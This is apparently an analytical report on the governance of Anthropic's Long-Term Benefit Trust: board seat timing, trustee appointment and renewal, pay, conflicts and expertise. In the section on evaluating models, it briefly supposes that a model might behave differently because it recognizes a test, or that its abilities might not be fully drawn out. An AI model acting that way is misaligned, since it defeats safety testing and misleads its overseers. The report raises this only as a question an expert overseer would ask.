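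Amodei might stay on the board after being dismissed as chief executive. The two positions are separate, and if Founder LLC's vote put him on the board, the Trust could not remove him. He might also keep his vote inside Founder LLC, depending on how its rules define a "continuing" founder. A new chief executive could then serve on the board with a predecessor who still helps choose three of the directors.

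The trustees cannot tell Class T directors how to vote. Directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, regardless of who elected them, and must themselves balance the interests that a public benefit corporation is required to consider. A Class T director who obeyed the trustees without forming an independent judgment could breach those duties.

Even with a 4–3 majority, the trustees therefore can't count on four votes for whatever they want. A director chosen for caution might study the evidence about a dangerous model and agree with management that the release was safe. The director probably knows more than the trustees, so this may be the system working as intended. But years of working closely with executives may also have made the director too trusting, and outsiders might not be able to tell the difference.

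The law gives Class T directors some room to resist a profitable but harmful deal. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to stockholders because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other factors along with the price.

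The founders' directors have the same freedom. According to Head Topics, Gadinis thinks the Trust can hold Anthropic accountable on matters such as AI safety only to a limited extent.

Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members are Narasimhan and Liddell, a former White House official. The committee fills a gap for which Anthropic lost marks in the 2025 assessment of AI developers' safety frameworks. Narasimhan is a publicly confirmed Trust appointee, so at least one director chosen by the Trust has a formal role in examining risks. The committee can investigate and warn, but a dispute over the chief executive would still go to the whole board.

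OpenAI's experience shows that a board with the formal power to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to do so in practice. In November 2023, its board dismissed Sam Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that he returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who held valuable equity. Two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. The directors gave way even though they did not answer to stockholders.

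Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told anxious investors and customers at the time that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. The Trust did not yet have the right to elect a majority of the board. It now does, and a board with a Trust-appointed majority would have the legal power to dismiss the chief executive. Israel's assurance is therefore more convincing as a claim that Anthropic's directors have stronger obligations to stockholders and would be less likely to act so abruptly.

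A board that dismissed Dario Amodei would face pressures much like those OpenAI's board faced. Employees hold stock, large partners have invested heavily, and six other co-founders might object. The Trust could support the directors better than investors could, because it could keep re-electing them during the dispute. But it could not make employees stay, and Anthropic would struggle to pursue its mission if its researchers left.

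### When the founders' share lapses

According to Lichtenberg, the Class F share disappears once Founder LLC has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so at least five would have to leave. Class A holders would then presumably decide the elections outside the Trust's control, since no other class has a general vote. The Class T share has no expiry date.

Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders largely run Anthropic through the Class F share, with the Trust taking over once enough of them have gone. The claim about the Trust is easier to accept, because the Trust would then become the largest single force in board elections. The claim about the founders needs more support, because the Class F share's 50.1% gives them only a minority of seats. They would largely run Anthropic if they could also veto the seventh director, or if the Trust's directors routinely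 deferred to them.

The lapse would also change directors' terms. KSL reports that the board would divide into three groups of similar size, with each director serving for three years. Seven directors would divide into groups of two, two and three. Only one group would come up for election each year, an arrangement called a staggered board. Large American companies have mostly abandoned staggered boards in favor of electing every director annually, which makes boards more responsive to stockholders.

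Staggered terms slow down a hostile takeover. If the three seats outside the Trust's control fell in different groups, an investor with most of the Class A votes would need three annual meetings to win them all, and would still have only three of the seven directors. While the Trust keeps its majority, it is the main obstacle to a takeover. The staggered terms would matter far more if the Class T share disappeared or passed to an unfriendly holder.

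Staggered terms could also slow down the Trust. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove a director from a staggered board only for cause, which generally means serious misconduct, not poor judgment. A charter can override that rule, and the S-1 cover describes a general power for the Trust to remove Class T directors without mentioning this limit. If the Trust cannot remove directors without cause after the founders' share lapses, trustees who lose confidence in a director might have to wait up to three years to choose another.

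## How quickly has the Trust filled the board seats it was entitled to?

The trustees took about eight months to fill their first seat on Anthropic's board, about ten to fill the second, and at least fifteen to fill the third. Fundraising gave the Trust the right to appoint a majority in November 2024, but the trustees did not fully use it. Anthropic announced a Trust-appointed majority on 14 April 2026, still more than a year before its own deadline.

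### Seat by seat

| Trust seat | Right arose | Right used | Gap | Director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | September 2023, the planned date | May 2024 | About 8 months | Jay Kreps |
| Second | July 2024 | May 2025 | About 10 months | Reed Hastings |
| Third | November 2024 | 13 February or 14 April 2026 | About 15 or 17 months | Chris Liddell if the Trust chose him, otherwise Vas Narasimhan |
| Fourth | By 13 February 2026 | 14 April 2026, if Liddell took the third seat | At least 2 months | Narasimhan, or nobody whom the Trust is known to have elected |

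Each gap ends on the date Anthropic announced the director, so the trustees may have chosen somewhat earlier. The dates when the second and third rights arose come from the reading of the charter in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. TIME published the same two months in May 2024, before either right arose. The September 2023 date is less firm because the blog post describes it as the plan for the first election, so the trustees may have missed a target rather than a legal deadline.

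The Trust had no fourth seat to fill while the board had five seats. The board grew to six directors when Liddell joined and to seven when Narasimhan joined, and a majority of either is four. If the Trust was already entitled to a majority of the seats, it had the right to fill a fourth by the day Liddell joined. The charter amendment that enlarged the board would show exactly when that right arose.

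### Who appointed whom

The Trust's role is clear for three of the four directors. Anthropic credited the Trust when it announced Kreps and Hastings, and also said the Trust appointed Narasimhan. According to Anthropic, the Trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, praised departing trustees in January 2026 for the Kreps and Hastings appointments.

It is unclear whether the Trust appointed Liddell. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) dates his appointment to 13 February, but Anthropic did not specify who had chosen him. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who counted the seats in mid-2026, first took Anthropic's claim of a majority to mean that the Trust had appointed Liddell. He later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei toward that majority.

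The mid-2024 charter lends this some support. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, once the Trust had its three seats, holders of preferred stock controlled one of the other two and holders of voting common stock controlled the last. After Hastings joined, the five directors were Kreps, Hastings, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, a venture capital firm. Razavi presumably held the preferred stockholders' seat. That left only one seat outside the Trust's three for the two Amodeis, so one of them probably held a seat that the Trust could have filled since November 2024.

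If Anthropic counted that person as a Trust appointee, the Trust had chosen three of the five directors by May 2025. It would then have lost its majority when Liddell joined as the sixth director and regained it when Narasimhan joined. If the Trust chose Liddell instead, it went from three of six directors to four of seven in April 2026, which better fits Anthropic's statement that Trust appointees "now make up a majority". But it would be odd for Anthropic to leave the Trust out of Liddell's announcement after crediting it in the previous two. Neither reading is confirmed.

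On both readings, the Trust's majority ended when Kreps stepped down on 22 May 2026, 38 days after Anthropic announced it. His departure left the Trust with at most three of six directors. Kingston had seen no timetable for replacing him, and it is unconfirmed whether the Trust filled the seat before the stock market listing.

### Early or late?

The charter set 24 May 2027 as the end of the four years Anthropic had promised. Directors elected by the trustees became a majority of the board in April 2026, 13 months before that date and 17 months after the trustees could first have elected a majority.

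The charter used money raised as a rough measure of the company's maturity, with the four-year limit as a backstop in case Anthropic raised money slowly. By that measure, in November 2024 Anthropic reached the stage at which the Trust's designers wanted a Trust majority. That date is therefore the better test of whether the Trust was doing its intended job, although Anthropic broke no promise by letting it pass without a Trust majority.

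The deadline also hasn't passed yet. If the Trust has elected only three of the six directors serving on 24 May 2027, the board will not have a Trust-elected majority that day, though Anthropic could say that the Trust has the right to elect a majority and did elect one in 2026. Kingston noticed that after Anthropic announced the majority, its standing description of the Trust still referred to that majority in the future tense.

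### Votes in the meantime

An unfilled seat changed how many votes the other directors needed to pass a proposal and who could block one. The table counts only directors whom Anthropic had publicly identified as the Trust's appointees. In the last three rows, the Trust is assumed to have been entitled to a majority of the enlarged board.

| Period | Directors in office | Named Trust appointees | Seats the Trust could fill |
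|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to May 2024 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| May to July 2024 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| July to November 2024 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| November 2024 to May 2025 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| May 2025 to February 2026 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| February to April 2026 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 14 April to 22 May 2026 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| From 22 May 2026, until any replacement | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Between November 2024 and May 2025, the Trust could fill three seats but had only one named appointee, Kreps, on the board. With all four directors present, a proposal needed three votes, so the two Amodeis could block anything by voting together, and Kreps needed the support of at least one of them to win a vote. Three Trust directors on a full board of five could have replaced the chief executive without anyone else's vote.

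Hastings's arrival made Razavi, a director from an investment firm, the likely deciding vote if the two Amodeis disagreed with the Trust's two named appointees. She held that position for more than eight months, although Anthropic had created the Trust so that investors would not have the final say. No such split is on record, and if the directors worked well together, they may never have come close to one.

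The empty seat could also have weakened the Trust's legal protection. As of mid-2024, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* required approval from at least 75% of the board, as well as a stockholder vote, to change the Trust's charter rights. If that threshold counted only directors in office, the three whom the Trust had not chosen could have approved a change over Kreps's objection, because three of four is exactly 75%. They would have needed his vote if it counted all five seats. On a full board, two Trust directors could have blocked the change under either method.

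The trustees' unused rights still had some value. Delaware law normally lets stockholders act in writing without calling a meeting, and the Trust was the only holder of Class T stock. In a crisis, the trustees could probably have filled an empty seat within days, and the other directors would have known it. But the new director would have had little time to learn the facts. And if one of the Amodeis occupied the third seat, filling it would have meant removing a founder from the board.

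### Why did it take so long?

Anthropic's announcements give no reason for the gaps, and no explanation from the trustees is on record. In June 2024, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* asked why the first election had come so late and how the trustees had selected Kreps, but the charter contains no answer to either question.

A careful search could explain much of the delay in filling the first two seats. The right to elect a director doesn't require the Trust to do so at once, and a poor choice could do more harm than a vacancy. Good candidates may have to sell shares in a competitor or wait out a restriction from an earlier government job. Kreps was running a company when he joined, and people in that position can't always become directors at short notice. But there is no direct evidence of how the trustees searched, and fifteen months or more would be a long search for the third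 director, given that the Trust's main job is choosing directors.

The Trust was also short of trustees. Two of the original five had left by April 2024, leaving three to do all of its work when its second and third rights to elect directors arose. The effect of these vacancies on the board seats is not well documented. The same three trustees were in office when Kreps joined the board and when Hastings joined a year later. Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, became a trustee only after that. Three trustees were therefore enough to hold the elections, though the shortage may have slowed them.

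Reluctance to take control fits the order of events better. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, left the board as Kreps arrived, and Hastings later joined as the fifth director. Neither appointment required the trustees to remove anyone. A third probably would have, and the trustees made no further appointment until the board had grown. They may have wanted to avoid a confrontation with the founders, or they may have thought that the director in the third seat was doing a good job. Both explanations fit the order of events, and no trustee has described the reasoning.

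Anthropic may also have influenced the timing. The trustees don't set the size of the board alone, so the later appointments depended partly on other people's decision to enlarge it. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* also gives largely commercial reasons for choosing him, stressing his experience of building technology businesses and the company's need for products that would suit more corporate customers. This shows that his appointment suited management, but not that management chose him or asked the trustees to wait. From November 2024 the trustees had the right to elect a third director on the existing board, and no document or testimony shows anyone at Anthropic trying to stop them.

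On this evidence, the trustees seem more likely to have chosen to delay filling the third seat than to have been unable to fill it. A larger or better-staffed group of trustees might therefore have made the same choice.

### The directors the Trust got

Kreps co-founded Confluent, which makes software for moving data between computer systems, and was its chief executive when he joined Anthropic's board. His knowledge of data infrastructure and open-source software was useful to a company selling AI to businesses, but it is not a background in preventing severe harm from AI.

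Hastings co-founded Netflix and stepped down as its co-chief executive in 2023. The Verge Today's *Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings Anthropic board of directors*, an unofficial copy of a report from The Verge, says that Anthropic valued his investments in education reform and in digital infrastructure in poorer countries. Hastings said in a statement that he believed in Anthropic's approach to developing AI. By October 2026 he was the lead independent director, according to the Reuters report published by KSL. At most companies, the lead independent director runs the outside directors' meetings without management. The role matters more at Anthropic because the board's chair, Daniela Amodei, is an executive.

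Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term. Bloomberg credits him with a key role in taking General Motors public. That experience was clearly useful to Anthropic, which appointed him about eight months before filing its own registration statement. Anthropic also cited his work in technology, public service and governance. He and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee, so it matters whether the Trust or others chose him.

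Narasimhan has the most relevant safety experience, though not in AI. He is a physician and scientist who heads Novartis, and Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. Earlier he worked on HIV/AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis programs in India, Africa and South America. Drug companies must show regulators evidence that a medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it, so he has long worked with officials who could refuse approval. He also sits on the board of the American drug industry's main trade association, which he used to chair, so he knows how companies lobby over regulation.

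None of the four had worked on AI safety, judging by the careers that Anthropic and press reports describe. Muehlhauser had worked on AI governance, and no one from that field replaced him when he left. A capable outsider with good advisers can spot a weak argument without running technical tests, but will have more trouble when the advisers disagree with management about whether a model is dangerous. The director best equipped to judge that dispute is Dario Amodei, who researched AI safety before he co-founded Anthropic and whose decisions the other directors are supposed to check.

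## Who chooses the trustees, and who can remove them?

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023, and sitting trustees have elected new ones since then, after consulting the company. Under the rules Anthropic described in 2023, trustees serve one-year terms, and their fellow trustees decide whether to renew them. As far as published accounts show, neither the chief executive nor the board has a vote on appointments or renewals. The main weakness is the short term, because a trustee who makes an unpopular decision could lose their seat within months without proof of misconduct.

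### The first five trustees

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing, and that it looked for strong character, thoughtfulness and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits. TIME reported in 2024 that Anthropic's executives picked them. Both can be true, since Dario and Daniela Amodei were executives as well as directors. On either account, people whom the Trust would help oversee chose its first members.

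Schuett and colleagues would have had a formation committee choose the trustees. That might have made the trustees somewhat more independent of management, although Anthropic would still have had to choose the committee.

The board's influence over the Trust's membership has since weakened. When Richard Fontaine became a trustee in 2025, the board had chosen all three sitting trustees as part of its original group. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, Neil "Buddy" Shah, the Trust's chair, was the only one of the three sitting trustees from that group. NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust* names the other two as Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar.

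People tend to choose successors they already trust, so a group that began with the board's picks could share the board's outlook for a long time. But other trustees, not management, chose three of the four trustees in office in July 2026.

### What consultation requires

When it announced Fontaine's appointment, Anthropic wrote that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Anthropic used the same phrase in January 2026, when Cuéllar joined.

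Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, write that the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about appointments and must consider their views. The lawyers don't mention any right for the directors or chief executive to refuse a candidate. Consulting people normally means giving them a real chance to comment and taking their comments seriously, without needing their agreement. If the trustees considered Amodei's objections to a candidate and elected that person anyway, they would have met the requirement as the lawyers describe it.

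According to Head Topics, the nominating committee must consent to the choice for the board's seventh seat, which gives the committee a veto. The rule for trustees calls for consultation, which differs from consent in ordinary legal usage, and a drafter who wanted to give Anthropic a veto over trustees could have required consent. But this compares two summaries, not the contracts themselves, and the Trust Agreement could define consultation more strictly.

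Anthropic could probably enforce the duty to consult. If the trustees elected someone without consulting the chief executive, the company could ask a court to set the election aside. The trustees would then have to consult him, but they could still elect the same person again.

A chief executive can discourage an appointment without having a veto. The trustees depend on Anthropic for much of what they know about it, so they have a practical reason to avoid a colleague whom management distrusts. A candidate who hears of opposition to their appointment may withdraw. Consultation also lets Anthropic suggest its own candidates. It is unclear who first proposed any of the later trustees.

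NDTV Profit quotes Daniela Amodei as saying that Bernanke's judgment would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies. Her approval doesn't show that she proposed him, and a company may reasonably welcome a well-qualified overseer. A trustee elected by the others despite management's objections would be better evidence of independence, but no such case is on record.

The consultation is also somewhat circular, because the directors whom the trustees must consult include those the trustees elected and can remove. A Class T director at risk of losing their seat could comment on who joins the group that decides whether they keep it.

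### Pay and shares

Over time, the trustees have been described as having less financial interest in Anthropic. In July 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported that the overseers' financial benefit from Anthropic's success would be "limited". Two months later, Anthropic called the trustees "financially disinterested". When it later announced the appointments of Fontaine and Cuéllar, it said that trustees have no financial stake in the company.

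In the S-1, Anthropic wrote that the Trust "is intended to operate as" a body of financially disinterested trustees. The phrase describes an aim, which investors could not easily treat as a guarantee. However, securities lawyers write cautiously by habit, and nothing suggests that any trustee holds shares.

The Trust's own stock gives the trustees nothing to gain either, and according to Head Topics they cannot sell it.

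Anthropic pays the trustees. Financial Express, citing the prospectus, reported that Shah receives a fixed annual fee as trustee and chair. A fixed fee doesn't rise with the share price, so it gives him no reason to favor profit over safety. But he still depends on the company for the money, which is why Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding.

It matters who sets the trustees' fee and whether Anthropic could cut or withhold it during a dispute, but neither is confirmed. A trustee who relied on the income would also have a reason to please whoever decides on renewal, though this matters less for people with secure careers elsewhere.

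Under a policy Anthropic adopted in September 2026, each outside director receives $100,000 a year in cash. Starting with the 2027 annual meeting, each will also receive stock awards worth $325,000 a year, so about three-quarters of a director's basic pay will come in stock. The policy covers Vas Narasimhan, whom the Trust elected.

Paying directors in shares creates one of the pressures that the Trust was meant to counter. The trustees have no shares, but the directors who vote on the company's strategy and its chief executive will have some. The trustees can still refuse to re-elect a director who puts the share price first, but only if they notice it happening.

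### Other ties

Owning no shares is a narrow test of independence. A trustee's employer might sell services to Anthropic, or the trustee's spouse might work there. A trustee might also hold Anthropic stock through an index fund, and such holdings will be harder to avoid now that the company trades publicly. Whether "no financial stake" rules out any of these ties is unconfirmed.

Philanthropy may be the most important gap. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. At the offering price of $83, those shares would be worth roughly $113 billion, based on Financial Express's figures and before the cost of exercising any options. La Nación reports that Anthropic has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund.

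All five original trustees led or had founded nonprofit organizations. Such a trustee could own no stock and still hope for a large gift to their organization from Anthropic's founders, whose ability to give depends on the company's share price. There is no evidence that a past or expected donation has influenced a trustee. A strong conflict rule would still require trustees to disclose gifts from the founders to organizations they run, and bar them from asking for such gifts while in office.

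Federal rules stop audit committee members from taking advisory fees from the company. Anthropic wrote that its trustees advise its leaders on critical decisions, and that Bernanke would also contribute to its economic research. Whether trustees can receive extra pay for such work is unconfirmed.

Even unpaid advice can complicate oversight, because a trustee who helped management plan a controversial release may be reluctant to criticize the directors who approved it. But working with Anthropic's staff may also teach a trustee things they would not learn from formal briefings.

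Two of the original trustees resigned over possible conflicts of interest. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organization RAND, stepped down to pre-empt conflicts, according to *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, told TIME that he resigned before taking a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Their resignations suggest that they took conflicts seriously, but each resignation leaves the Trust with one fewer member. For a narrow conflict, a trustee could instead sit out a single vote, if the Trust Agreement allows it.

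### One-year terms and renewal

Morley and colleagues explain that the one-year term makes trustees face frequent reevaluation by their peers. The other trustees can therefore drop a trustee by electing someone else when the term ends. Morley and colleagues don't mention any requirement for a special majority or a stated reason.

That is less protection from removal than Schuett and colleagues recommend. The Trust does better on the narrower question of who decides, because trustees decide whether to remove one another and management has no vote.

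It is unclear from the lawyers' summary whether re-electing a trustee counts as an appointment and so falls under the duty to consult. If it does, Anthropic's chief executive and directors would comment every year on whether each trustee should stay. If it doesn't, they have a formal say only when a new trustee joins. The difference matters a great deal to a trustee who has recently angered the chief executive.

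The published accounts from 2023 describe no power or grounds for dismissing a trustee in the middle of a term. Under general trust law, Delaware's Court of Chancery can still remove a trustee who has committed a breach of trust or is unfit to serve, or when trustees quarrel so badly that they cannot run the trust. The trust's creator, presumably Anthropic, can ask the court to do this. The Trust Agreement may add to these rules or change them.

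A court case would be public and slow, whereas trustees can decline to renew a colleague's term quickly and privately. Outsiders might not recognize a non-renewal, because the departing trustee would look much like one who had chosen to leave after a year or two.

### What changed by 2026

Neither the S-1 nor earlier sources confirm any change to the trustees' one-year term or their control of appointments, but such a change could have gone largely unnoticed. Morley and colleagues write that the trustees and directors could amend the Trust's rules without a stockholder vote until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. During that period, which lasted more than a year, the trustees could have agreed to longer terms or new grounds for dismissal.

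The S-1 changed who the trustees must consult. If they must still consult the whole board, the founders now choose some of the people who comment on new trustees, because their Class F share lets them decide who fills the other board seats. The chief executive, who is one of the founders, also comments.

### Who can take a trustee to court?

Morley and colleagues write that Anthropic and its large, long-term stockholders can enforce the Trust Agreement. This right does not let them dismiss trustees at will, because whoever sues has to show that a trustee broke the rules. Electing a director whom the chief executive dislikes would not in itself be a breach, but skipping the consultation or hiding a payment from a competitor might be.

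The size of the stake and the holding period determine who could sue now that the company has public stockholders, but neither is confirmed. The lawyers refer to a percentage of the company's "equity", which normally means ownership rather than votes, so Amazon and Google might qualify even though their Class N shares carry no general vote. The founders might also qualify because they have held large stakes since the company's early days. People who bought shares in the offering would presumably have to wait.

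The board would ordinarily decide whether Anthropic sues in its own name. If Class T directors held a majority of the board, they could therefore stop the company from suing the trustees who elected them. If the board split 3–3, they could not, and a case that management had already started might continue.

Even a weak lawsuit might persuade a trustee to leave, because most trustees have other jobs and the case could mean months of dealing with lawyers. A trustee's position would be much safer if the Trust Agreement required Anthropic to cover legal costs even in suits Anthropic itself brought, but no such term is confirmed.

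Somebody needs to be able to sue the trustees if, for example, three of them sold their votes to a rival company. At the Trust, only the company and its investors clearly can. Morley and colleagues compare the trustees to the directors of a hospital or similar nonprofit, who also appoint their own successors. But a state attorney general can usually sue a charity's managers for betraying its purpose, and Morley and colleagues describe no public official with that role at the Trust.

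### A trustee backs a director whom management opposes

Suppose the Trust has five members, A to E, whose terms all end on 30 June. At the end of January, A proposes a director whom Anthropic's managers oppose. The Trust elects the director by three votes to two, with D and E voting against.

If Head Topics is right about the board's seventh seat, and the example involved that seat, management would not need to do anything to A, because the nominating committee could refuse its consent. The example therefore assumes one of the three seats that the Trust fills by itself.

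| Who wants A to go | What they could do | When A could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Other trustees | Decline to renew A | 30 June, five months later |
| Chief executive or directors | Try to persuade the other trustees | 30 June, if they succeed |
| Anthropic | Ask a court to remove A | No fixed date, and only with legal grounds |
| Stockholders with a large, long-held stake | Sue A for breaking the Trust Agreement | No fixed date, and only if the court orders it |
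| A big enough majority of stockholders | Change the Trust's rules | Depends on the override rules |

Management's quickest dependable route is to wait for June, when A is up for renewal. The result depends on whether trustees can vote on their own renewal, a detail missing from the published accounts. If A can vote, A, B and C can keep A in office unless management wins over B or C. If A cannot, the vote is tied, with B and C against D and E.

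A tie might leave A in place until the trustees agree on a successor, or it might leave the seat empty. If the seat were empty and B's renewal came up next, D and E would outvote C on whether to keep B, and could then drop C without opposition. D and E, who lost the argument in January, would control the Trust by July and could also remove the director. The order of renewals matters as much as the tie rule. If D's seat came up first, A, B and C could drop D and keep their majority.

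Real trustees would probably compromise long before this happened, but the example shows that routine provisions about ties and expiry dates matter a lot. A sensible agreement would let trustees stay until their successors take office, and would not let all five terms end on the same day.

Management in the example would only have to give its opinion of A, which the trustees might be obliged to ask for. Nobody would have to break a rule or dismiss anyone. A trustee who foresaw this in January might decide that the director was not worth the trouble, and no outsider would learn that the short term had affected the vote.

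### Would a longer term be better?

An alternative is a longer term during which trustees can be dismissed only for cause, such as serious misconduct. The table compares the 2023 rules with a non-renewable five-year term.

| | One year, renewable by colleagues | Five years, dismissal only for cause |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait to drop a trustee over an honest decision | 1 year | 5 years |
| Average wait, if the dispute could arise at any time | 6 months | 2½ years |
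| Renewal votes in five years of service | 4 | None |
| Dealing with a diligent trustee whose judgment is poor | Choose someone else at the end of the year | Wait for the term to end |

When Bernanke led the Federal Reserve, he worked under rules closer to the second column. Its governors had 14-year terms, and the law allowed the president to remove them only for cause. His term as chair was four years, so he needed reappointment to keep that post, but he could have stayed on as a governor without it. When he joined the Trust, Shah praised his independence at the Fed and called it part of "the standard we look for in Trustees". Under the 2023 rules, he has much less formal protection as a trustee than he had at the Fed.

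Short terms made sense at the start. Nobody had run a body quite like the Trust, and Anthropic expected to have made mistakes in designing it. If the board had misjudged one of its five picks, one-year terms let the other trustees correct that without accusing anyone of misconduct. Short terms also make it easier to recruit people who run other organizations, and easier for them to leave when a conflict appears.

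This case gets weaker as the Trust matures. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it designed the stockholder majority required for an override to grow as the Trust gained power. It expected experience to reduce the need for changes while the stakes rose. The same reasoning supports longer terms for trustees once they can elect most of the board. There is no public confirmation that Anthropic and the trustees have lengthened the terms for this reason.

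Longer terms would not answer the objection that a self-renewing group is accountable to nobody outside it. There is no known limit on the number of terms, so three trustees who agreed with one another could keep their seats for decades and fill the other two with friends. They might be excellent trustees, but a critic of OpenAI's governance told Fortune that such arrangements must be judged by imagining successors "who are not as congenial" as the people now in charge.

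A large enough stockholder vote can override the trustees, so the objection is overstated if it means that nobody can act against them. But stockholders have a stake in the company, and the people the Trust is supposed to protect have no comparable power.

A single five-year term would address part of the problem, because trustees would have no renewal to worry about when they voted and no faction could keep its seats indefinitely. Anthropic and the trustees could also agree to publish the reasons whenever a trustee left early. If the terms were staggered, one of the five seats would open each year, so a new majority would take at least three years to form unless other trustees resigned or lost their seats for cause. The drawback would be a slower response to a bad appointment, which matters in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

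## Do the trustees have technical expertise, and have the seats stayed filled?

Paul Christiano is the only trustee so far to have come from AI safety research, and he left in April 2024. After that, no trustee had a career in AI research or a related technical field until the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October 2026. The Trust had its full five trustees for only about three of the 38 months between September 2023, when Anthropic named the first group, and November 2026, when the company listed on the stock market.

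### Everyone who has served

| Trustee | Start | End | Background on joining | Stated reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | December 2023 | Head of RAND, a policy research organization | To pre-empt conflicts of interest |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | April 2024 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | To join the US AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 | January 2026 | Head of Evidence Action, a global health nonprofit | Term ended |
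| Zach Robinson | 2023 | January 2026 | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a nonprofit | Term ended |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | 2023 | In office | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | – |
| Richard Fontaine | June 2025 | In office | Head of the Center for a New American Security | – |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January 2026 | August 2026 | Head of the Carnegie Endowment; former California Supreme Court justice | To become an Anthropic executive |
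| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 | In office | Economist; former chair of the Federal Reserve | – |
| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 | In office | Harvard physicist; former dean of science | – |

The five founding trustees may have taken office a few months before September 2023, since Anthropic created the Trust's stock in May 2023. For later trustees, the start dates given are those of the public announcements. Sources usually date Matheny's departure to December 2023, and he had certainly left by April 2024.

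The trust had four trustees after Stubbs joined on 21 October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that Stubbs took one of two open seats. The other had been vacant since Cuéllar left in August. No fifth trustee is known to have been announced in the weeks between Stubbs's appointment and the listing.

Some accounts of the stock market filings could give the impression that all five seats are filled. Head Topics refers to "the five trustees" voting the Class T share as a unit, but five is the number in the Trust's design. Financial Express, summarizing the revised prospectus, says more carefully that the Trust is intended to have five.

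### Four fields of expertise

When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it described five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The table matches the trustees to those fields at four dates.

| Field | September 2023 | May 2024 | Mid-July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Christiano | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| National security | Matheny | Nobody | Fontaine, Cuéllar | Fontaine, Stubbs |
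| Public policy | Matheny | Nobody | Fontaine, Cuéllar, Bernanke | Fontaine, Bernanke |
| Social enterprise | Shah, Bahl, Robinson | Shah, Bahl, Robinson | Shah | Shah |

Some of these placements are debatable. Shah and Bahl had worked on public health programs, so they arguably knew something about public policy. Robinson came from effective altruism, a movement that treats AI risk as a leading concern, and was probably familiar with the arguments about it. But from April 2024 to June 2025, all three trustees were nonprofit leaders, and none specialized in AI or national security. Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings joined the board during that period.

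Cuéllar, who served for less than seven months, came closest of the trustees to having technical expertise. According to Anthropic, he had co-led California's working group on frontier AI models with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. He had also begun organizing classes on AI at Stanford Law School nearly a decade earlier. His expertise was in how governments should regulate AI, which is useful for overseeing a company but different from knowing how to test a model.

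In July 2026, Anthropic summed up the four trustees' experience as "global health, national security, law, policy, and economics", a list that did not include AI safety. Three months later, its S-1 again listed the original four fields, starting with AI safety, as the expertise that the trustees are "intended" to have. The wording is accurate, but an investor could easily have read it as a description of the trustees then in office.

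### What the Trust lost with Christiano

Christiano's Alignment Research Center works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. Its evaluation team had tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for dangerous abilities.

An example shows how this experience could help an overseer. Suppose managers tell the trustees that a new model failed at a dangerous task in 95% of attempts. That sounds reassuring. But if the attempts are independent of one another, a person who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success:

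1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Most scientists would think of this, but an alignment researcher would also ask whether the testers had tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, and whether the model had behaved differently because it recognized the test. The 95% figure means little without those answers, and someone new to the field might not know to ask for them.

Trustees' technical expertise matters mainly when they judge candidates for the board. Christiano left about a month before Anthropic announced the Trust's first director, Kreps. He may have helped with the search, but no trustee with his background has been in office when Anthropic announced a director the Trust chose.

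Christiano, however, was less of an outsider than the other trustees. He had written research papers with Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah before they co-founded Anthropic. AI safety is a small field, and the people best able to challenge Anthropic's leaders are often their former colleagues. Many of the others work for AI companies, own shares in them, or work for governments that test their models. A trustee from another profession may find it easier to be independent but harder to recognize a weak answer from Anthropic's leaders.

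### Does Stubbs pass the test?

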